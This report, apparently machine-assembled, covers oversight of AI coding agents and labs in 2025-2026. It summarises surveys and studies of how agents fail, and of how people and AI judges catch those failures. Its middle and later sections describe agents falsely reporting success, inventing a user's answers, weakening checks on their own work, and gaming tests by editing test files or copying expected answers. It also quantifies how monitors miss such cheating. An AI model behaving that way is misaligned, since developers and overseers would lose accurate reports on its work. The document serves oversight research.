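The rule that graders never read a model's reasoning may also matter less if models do more of their important thinking without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

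### What outside reviewers could find

Outside review has a mixed record here. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 in February, two months before Anthropic disclosed that the 8% error had affected that model. METR used public documents, its own tests and some unpublished material from Anthropic. Reviewers who work from a lab's description of its training are unlikely to find an error the lab has overlooked, unless they can also inspect the training code or samples of what the graders received.

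Outsiders can find more when they have access to a working system. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none was as serious as the weaknesses it already knew about.

Outsiders can also improve a lab's account of an error after the lab has found it. METR helped clarify what happened with Opus 4. Redwood at first struggled to judge OpenAI's main claims because crucial information was missing, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. OpenAI has also published many of its tests for monitoring reasoning so that other labs can run them, though some depend on private data.

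### What labs choose to disclose

Labs decide how much of this the public learns. Anthropic removed some passages from its risk report to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. OpenAI did not reveal how much reinforcement learning it had done. Redwood considered this the most important missing fact, because even a weak penalty can matter if the training run is large enough. Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable if readers trust the company, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects it of choosing evidence selectively.

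The clearest evidence of harm comes from Google's small run, which affected no product. For the released models, OpenAI found no measurable damage and Anthropic said it did not know whether there was damage. The difference may be because small runs are easier to study, but labs may also be more willing to publish bad news about a model nobody uses.

These disclosures can't show how common the error is or which lab is most careful, because a lab that never scanned for the error might have nothing to disclose. In its article on Anthropic's errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training rewards. OpenAI then found through a scan that it had made the same mistake.

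## Coding agents reach every engineer, 2025 and 2026

The people who broke the rule about reasoning worked at AI labs, where colleagues could explain why the rule existed. Most users of coding agents are non-specialists with no such colleagues. Many have had to learn when to believe an agent's reports while already depending on those reports.

### From a minority to a majority in a year

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its report *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share using any AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents came later and spread faster. Another Stack Overflow report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), compares the 2025 answers about agents with those of 1,100 people in April 2026.

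| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| Not yet, but planning to | 17% | 4% |
| Other AI tools only | 37% | 16% |
| No AI tools | 14% | 21% |

If these figures are right, about three in five of the people who used agents daily in April 2026 had been doing so for less than a year, so newcomers had few experienced colleagues to copy. But the share using no AI also rose, which suggests that the two surveys reached somewhat different people. The growth rate is therefore only approximate. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that respondents to the annual survey choose to take part and mostly hear about it from Stack Overflow.

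Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey drew 30,903 responses. Among developers who used AI, 66% used coding agents, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20% used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers at once.

Companies give higher figures. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reported that 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals surveyed by Google used AI at work. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reported that by the second quarter of 2026 adoption was close to 100% and AI wrote more than half of the code that developers merged into their products. DX sells software for measuring engineering teams, so its customers may not be typical. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, as quoted in The Stack. The share of code attributed to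 AI depends on how a company counts lines that an agent drafted and a person rewrote.

Most developers say they supervise their agents. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own, and 60% blocked agents from changing systems without approval. In Stack Overflow's annual *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions.

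So supervising an agent already looks like a norm, but these survey answers don't show how well people do it. An engineer who only reads the agent's statement that the tests passed may feel that she has verified the work, and she could truthfully give the same answer as one who ran the tests herself.

### Training that nobody has measured

Octopus Deploy's *2026 AI Pulse Report* (2026) cites an earlier report in which 77% of executives said they had set up formal AI training programmes. The figure doesn't show what the programmes taught, how many engineers took them or whether anyone worked differently afterwards. Executives may also view the programmes more favourably than their staff do.

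*State of Development 2026* (2026), a survey of 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK by the software company Temporal, opens by describing people who work out how to use agents "mostly alone and often guessing". This line was written to attract readers and is not a survey result, but it fits what practitioners said about responsible AI in 2024, when many were teaching themselves from whatever they could find.

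In the 2026 annual survey, 79% of developers wanted to improve their AI skills, and 52% were learning new coding skills. "AI skills" could mean writing better instructions for an agent, running several at once or checking what they report. Google's machine learning courses of the 2010s mostly taught engineers to make models work, and employers who are paying for agents have the same reason to start by teaching engineers to make them work. None of these surveys asked whether people had learned how agents fail.

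### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

Several news reports in early 2026 suggested that Amazon had tightened its review rules after agents caused problems. Amazon confirms that it introduced one new rule but denies introducing the better-known one.

Amazon adopted the confirmed rule after a service that shows customers their cloud-computing costs failed in one of its 39 regions in December 2025. According to GeekWire, employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without human intervention. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can damage only what someone has given it access to. The rule requires peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon did not specify in its statement whether this applies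 to an agent's access as well as a person's.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a later Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

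In a statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company had since updated its guidance. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone had deleted the reference before the meeting.

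An executive may have proposed the rule, and Amazon may never have adopted it, so Amazon is not a reliable example of a company that requires senior sign-off.

Such a rule might have helped with the outdated wiki, if the senior engineer had known that the page was old. But if she had six junior colleagues who each made five AI-assisted changes a day, she would spend five hours a day signing them off at ten minutes per change. DX reports that code review is already becoming more of a bottleneck as companies use more AI, and that Dropbox has agents check code before a person sees it. A reviewer with 30 changes waiting has good reason to skim. Microsoft's file-by-file sign-off in 2002 had the same weakness, but its developers had two months with no other work.

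### What EU law requires of employers

The European Union legally requires organisations to support their staff's AI skills, though the duty is weaker than it was. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that people using AI on their behalf were adequately competent with it. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace this duty with encouragement. The final text falls between the two. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

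Organisations that provide or use AI systems must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and contractors who work with those systems. They must consider what these people already know and where they will use the systems. Under a new sentence in the rule, organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains the amended duty in *AI literacy*. The duty applies to organisations of any size in any sector and covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots, so it presumably applies to a company whose engineers use a coding agent. The law does not require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer.

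The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This covers knowledge, so a company could probably comply with a well-designed slideshow, without giving engineers the time to read an agent's log or the authority to hold back a release when the log doesn't match the agent's summary.

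The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. Such records would show only that training happened. More usefully, the regulator advises companies to evaluate regularly whether the measures have met their objectives. But each company sets its own objectives, and "understands the risks of AI" is much harder to assess than "can tell from a log whether the agent ran the tests". The amended article calls for a European board to recommend common objectives, which could make the duty more concrete. The regulator also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, so employers have some reason to care about more than attendance.

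### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how agents fail in everyday use, relies on developers' complaints. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, the shared folders where teams keep a project's code. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had published with their code, going back to September 2024. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions that developers had agreed to share in early 2026.

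An AI model read each session and listed the episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of them because the log didn't support them. Sometimes the developer had shown no displeasure, and sometimes the agent might have done the work outside the visible log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

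| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer meant | 27% | Built endless scrolling when asked to split a list into pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete, though it failed on first use |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
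| Misdiagnosed a problem | 12% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than it was asked | 10% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Got a command wrong | 3% | Used syntax that the developer's system didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. For example, more than a quarter of the misreports also involved a broken instruction, when the agent claimed to have met a condition it had not met.

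In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it. The severity labels are the least reliable part of the study, because the model's labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

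Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) ended with a visible resolution. Some of the others may also have been fixed, because developers complain when something fails but seldom write back to confirm that it now works. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after a correction from the developer. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers continuing to watch the agents, and that this will be hard to sustain as agents take on longer tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but the 91.49% figure is weaker support than it looks. The count leaves out mistakes that agents notice before anyone complains, so the study can't show how often agents correct themselves.

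Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message. Misreports made up a growing share of the objections, but they may have become rarer. For example, if objections fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while the share about misreports rose from 20% to 25%, objections about misreports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages. When the researchers analysed code editor and command line sessions separately, the share didn't rise significantly in either group. Part of the overall rise may reflect a shift to the command line, where misreports are more common.

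Developers usually work closely with the agent on small changes in an editor, but more often hand over whole tasks on the command line. Developers in editors objected about once every eight messages, and those on the command line about once every 20. Agents may make fewer mistakes on the command line, or developers may notice fewer of them. Yet when damage did occur on the command line, 39% of it reached beyond the code to things like live websites and outside services, compared with 14% in editors.

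### Failures that nobody mentions

The study contains only failures that developers noticed and wrote about, so it cannot show what share of failures they caught. The researchers counted roughly 3,640 episodes of misreporting, which would imply a total of about 4,000 if developers catch 90% of misreports and about 12,000 if they catch 30%. Objections fell over time, which could mean that agents had improved or that developers had stopped checking. The count also leaves out mistakes that some developers fix by hand without mentioning them.

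The number of objections depends on how they are defined. In an earlier analysis of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found developers pushing back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues, who cite that analysis, required clearer evidence and grouped related messages into one episode.

To find what developers missed, someone has to compare the agent's claims with the record of what it did. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tried this in 2026 with 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff's work. An AI model read each full transcript, collected the agent's statements about its work and looked for commands and results that supported them. If an agent wrote that all tests had passed but the transcript contained no test run, the model counted a false success report. A caveat excused the agent only if it named exactly what the agent had not checked, and a false claim still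 counted if the agent later apologized for it.

In one session, the agent correctly reported that 256 tests had passed; the log showed 256 passes. In another, the agent listed a new menu link as verified, although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent couldn't get past. This report was false, but the error was minor and the user could check the link at a glance.

In the third case, which was severe, the agent was supposed to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file of decisions for other agents to follow. The user found out only when they saw the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

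Transluce called a false report severe if it had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code was already live, or if it was blatant, as with the invented answers. It found severe false success reports in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. On a separate measure, the rate at which agents seriously weakened a check on their own work was 1.9%. A second AI model argued against each severe verdict before Transluce accepted it. This guards against wrongly accusing the agent, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. Transluce also found it hard to detect agents that misled people by leaving something out.

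The developers in the larger study objected to misreports about 18 times per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's figure. The two results are compatible, because developers also complained about minor misreports and sometimes complained several times in a session. But the gap doesn't show how many severe cases developers caught.

Nobody appears to have matched the severe cases with developers' reactions, although both studies used SWE-chat. A researcher could check whether the developer objected to each severe false report, carried on as if it were true or ended the session. The share who objected would roughly measure how often developers catch these reports in real work. If 1.8% of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in the larger study contain a severe case, that is about 104 sessions, enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points.

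Transluce's model read the developers' messages along with everything else, and a complaint like the one about the invented answers makes a false report much easier to find. The researcher's sample would therefore contain too many cases that developers had caught, and the catch rate would come out too high. The researcher could remove this bias by hiding from the model everything the developer wrote after the false report. A developer's silence would still be hard to interpret, since the developer may have believed the report or may have fixed the work without saying so. Developers who share their sessions publicly may also be more careful than most.

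### 635 flags a day

A company could run a similar checker on all its engineers' sessions and have people review what it flags. Suppose the engineers run 10,000 sessions a day and 180 of them contain a severe false success report, the same 1.8% rate as in the public data. Suppose also that the checker catches 80% of those sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
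|---|---|---|---|
| Severe false success report | 180 | 144 | 36 |
| No severe false success report | 9,820 | 491 | 9,329 |
| Total | 10,000 | 635 | 9,365 |

Of the checker's 635 flags, 144 (23%) are real. Most are false because severe cases are rare. The checker flags 80% of the 180 severe cases, which is 144, and 5% of the 9,820 other cases, which is 491. It still discriminates better than the hypothetical code-review team, with a d' of about 2.5 compared with about 1.5.

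The flags still save a lot of effort, because about one in every four or five flagged sessions contains a severe case, compared with about one in 56 sessions opened at random. But at ten minutes per flag, reading them all takes 106 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people. The next table shows how that changes with a better checker.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Share that are real | Hours to read them |
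|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 635 | 23% | 106 |
| 95% | 5% | 662 | 26% | 110 |
| 80% | 1% | 242 | 60% | 40 |

Cutting false alarms helps reviewers far more than catching more of the severe cases. A company that chose a checker by catch rate alone would pick the one in the second row, and its reviewers would hardly notice the difference.

Few companies would hire 13 people for this, so the flags would probably go to the engineers who ran the sessions. An engineer with ten sessions a day would get about three flags a week. More than a quarter of engineers would find that their first five flags were all false. These engineers would reasonably conclude that the flags are usually wrong and start to dismiss them after a glance, as the hospital's staff did with most of their phishing lessons. If engineers dismissed 40% of the real flags this way, the company would act on only 86 of its 180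 severe cases, even though its checker catches 80% of them.

Engineers could also check unflagged sessions less carefully, because someone who assumes the checker has dealt with the problem has less reason to look. About one in 260 of these sessions contains a severe case that the checker missed. Experiments on reliance and warnings can measure how much less carefully people look.

The arithmetic makes the checker look slightly worse than it is, because some of the 491 false alarms would be about reports that really were false, but only in minor ways, like the one about the menu link. An engineer might be glad to hear about those, or might decide they aren't worth ten minutes each, so the company has to choose how serious a problem must be before the checker interrupts her.

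Narrower checks would take less of the engineer's attention. An ordinary program can search the log to see whether the agent ran the tests before saying they passed. The engineer would then only have to judge whether the tests covered what she cared about.

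## Teaching people to catch an AI system's errors

Whether or not a checker flags a session, the engineer still has to decide how far to believe the agent's report. Researchers have studied such decisions mostly with students, doctors and paid volunteers, by giving them advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and recording what they accept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite mistakes, over-reliance, such as accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, such as ignoring good output. Counting both catches (rejecting wrong advice) and false alarms (rejecting right advice) can show whether a lesson makes people better at telling good output from bad or only more suspicious.

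### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

The simplest lesson is a line of small print under a chatbot saying that it can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

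The trial shows less than its title suggests. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no wrong advice to catch. The students also rarely took the advice, so the warning had little to prevent. The result is imprecise enough that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

Other studies also give little support to general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting where the model was unsure, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method led people to accept wrong advice less often in at least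 some versions of the task, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where a particular AI system tended to fail. People then found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For a coding agent, a specific warning might be that agents sometimes report test runs that never happened, so the engineer should look for the test command in the log. She then knows what to check, which she wouldn't learn from a general warning that "AI can make mistakes."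 But a specific warning probably won't help with errors it doesn't mention, and somebody has to update it when the agent changes.

### Lessons on how AI works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a longer explanation on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight ChatGPT answers to maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

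| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d', calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Only the increase in the second row is statistically significant. The text made students more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although 36 students are too few to measure this ability (d') precisely. Students who spent longer on wrong answers rejected more of them, and the same was true of right answers.

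Many of the students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT probably hadn't found the mistake. When they rejected one, they could choose another answer from a list that no longer included ChatGPT's. This happened 69 times across both groups, and students chose correctly 22 times, about as often as they would have by guessing.

A short text sometimes works. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But more recent work better supports a longer lesson with practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why a chatbot can give fluent but wrong answers, then worked in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt (the instruction given to the chatbot) would get a good answer, tried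 it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended a workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out essential information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
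| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average d' for telling the prompts apart | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference in d' could be due to chance (p = .15). But the pupils also became better at judging the chatbot's answers, and did not become significantly more likely to reject complete prompts. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. The workshop did not use science problems like those in the test, so the habit carried over to a new subject. Nobody tested whether it would also carry over to a new kind of error.

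The school assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to the workshop, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts, since the benefit of phishing lessons seemed to fade within weeks.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Bad AI advice still misled doctors who had taken a much longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which every doctor had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got sound suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in both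 groups consulted it, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, puts the gap at 14 percentage points, with the group given sound advice scoring 84.9%.

The trial shows that doctors can still make many errors after 20 hours of training. It can't establish Patel's conclusion that this "isn't an education problem", because it had no untrained doctors to compare with. Without the course, the gap might have been 14 points or 30.

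### Answering before the AI does

Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts people's habit of accepting an AI's suggestions, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in 2021 with people making decisions about nutrition. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises the evidence since then, reports that cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more dependably than having the AI explain itself. It also reports that three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

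The designs that reduce over-reliance the most are often the ones users find most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An engineer with a deadline would probably look for a way to switch such a design off. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also make people defend their own when the AI is right. The medical students in the warning trial all chose a diagnosis before seeing ChatGPT's and kept it about five times out of six, though the trial doesn't show what they would have done if the advice had come first.

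Before reading a coding agent's report on a day's work, an engineer can write down what would convince her that the work is done. For a function that calculates delivery dates, she might list three dates that are not in the tests, with the right answer for each. This gives her something to compare with the code's output and takes a few minutes, whereas writing the code herself first would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Nobody seems to have tested this method on engineers.

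It helps to make an AI's answers quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Paying people for correct answers may not make up for a check that takes too much effort. In a study covered by The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Paying for accuracy raised AI users' share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right.

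### Watching an AI system fail

People might also learn from seeing an AI system's mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, and earned ten cents if they were right. The researchers varied how many attempts failed and whether the failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents.

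| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People became warier of the tool as they saw more failures, but much less than the failures seemed to justify. Their expected winnings fell by 20 cents, while their bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could write good ones. Their bids did not differ significantly depending on whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it can't show whether people got better at spotting a bad diagram.

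A good practice exercise would show people both sound and flawed work, ask them to judge each piece, and then tell them what they had missed. The French workshop came close, but it combined practice with explanation, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Medical schools are starting to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a built-in chatbot. The pilot offers only early evidence.

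### Experts who trust the AI less

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel. Everyone read a short guide to praising students well, then judged whether tutors' comments followed it. In most rounds, participants saw a verdict from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The table averages the four versions with AI advice. The rate of rejecting right advice, and therefore d', can be calculated from the accuracy and error rates in the paper.

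| | Trained tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected | 18% | 11% |
| d' | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more of both, and because most of the advice was right, they scored lower. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, though that would still be a poor policy where missed errors can do serious harm.

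Comparing the tutors with the panel is a weak test of expertise, because the tutors did no better even without AI. Their experience apparently gave them confidence without improving their performance at this task. The study also found that written explanations from the AI made people accept more of its wrong verdicts. A coding agent's summary of its own work is also a written explanation, so an engineer may do better to look at the test results before reading it.

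Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee good judgement. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who knew it very well. But *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

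Which kind of knowledge helps more probably depends on the error. The Estonian students needed better maths, because a wrong solution looked as fluent as a right one. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak will accept it from an agent as readily as from a colleague. Knowledge of AI helps more when an agent falsely reports success, because an engineer can check the log to see whether the tests ran even if she doesn't understand the code. To catch a misread request, she needs to know what the user wanted, which neither kind of course can teach.

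### Test-gaming, clear and unclear

None of these experiments trained engineers to spot test-gaming, flattery or false success reports. The closest substitute with programmers is the code-review experiment, in which a short instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found a security flaw, but people had planted those flaws. The French workshop came closest to testing such training, but Clerc and colleagues say it did not cover flattery. Teaching people to notice flattery may be especially hard, because an answer that agrees with what they already believe gives them no reason to check it.

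The evidence is better on how hard test-gaming is to recognise. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems with test files the agents could read and edit, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers or changing the tests. The researchers had AI models judge the solutions, kept some tests hidden from the agents, and looked for edited test files. They then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

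Nine of the problems were faulty. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but its test accepted only one pair, beginning with 20250126. An agent could hardly pass without copying that number from the test file. Whether this counts as cheating depends on whether the user cares more about the written problem or the test. The next table shows how well GPT-5 judged solutions by two of the agents.

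| | Clear problems | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged | 290 | 18 |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 1 | 2 |
| Cheating missed | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5 made one mistake in 290 on the clear problems and four in 18 on the faulty ones. It had not seen the tests, which partly explains the misses. The figures are rough because there were only 12 cases of cheating. The researchers also spot-checked the unflagged solutions rather than reviewing them all, so they may have overlooked cheating that the judges missed.

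Some solutions fell between honest work and cheating. One agent wrote code that worked out the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned but not as cheating. Such solutions sometimes passed even the hidden tests. Failing a hidden test didn't prove cheating, either. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were cheating, three used similar shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

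### Leaving the review to another AI

AI judges do well on clear cases but seem less reliable on longer, messier work, so companies that use them for review may still need to train their engineers to catch errors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test made of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, about half of which contain cheating. An AI model wrote the conversations and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cheating and false alarms. When it read single conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheating.

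The AI judges were fairly good at identifying mechanical tricks, such as editing a test, but poor when they had to understand the purpose of the work. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well in both cases, but human reviewers also decided the right answers, which may have favoured people. Both benchmarks used models released by January 2026, and newer models are probably better judges.

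AI judges also often cleared an agent that had cheated if the user failed to notice and accepted the work, on the grounds that "the user explicitly accepted this". Such a judge is more likely to miss the cases the engineer misses, which are the ones where she most needs its help. A company could reduce this problem by hiding from the judge whatever the engineer wrote after the agent's report, while keeping her original request, which the judge needs.

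False alarms are a burden even with a good automated monitor. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, which found that GPT-5 had cheated in 18 of 789 attempts at longer tasks. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest attempts. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 cases and raise about 35 false alarms, so someone would have to read about 50 transcripts to find 15 real cases.

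In a sensible division of labour, ordinary software would do the mechanical checks, such as running hidden tests and looking for edited test files. An AI judge could read everything else and flag what looks wrong. A person would then decide the cases that depend on what the user meant, such as whether the agent should have corrected a faulty test or reported it. That person would also decide whether to hold back the release.

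These are the hardest cases, and an engineer who sees only a few flagged sessions a week gets little practice at judging them. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who studied AI help with spotting misinformation, warn that handing a task to AI can weaken people's ability to do it alone. Engineers could practise on the TRACE conversations, since these come with verdicts and include about as many sound examples as flawed ones. A trainer could also save some kinds of cheating for the final test, to see whether engineers had learned to recognise cheating in general or only the kinds they had practised on.
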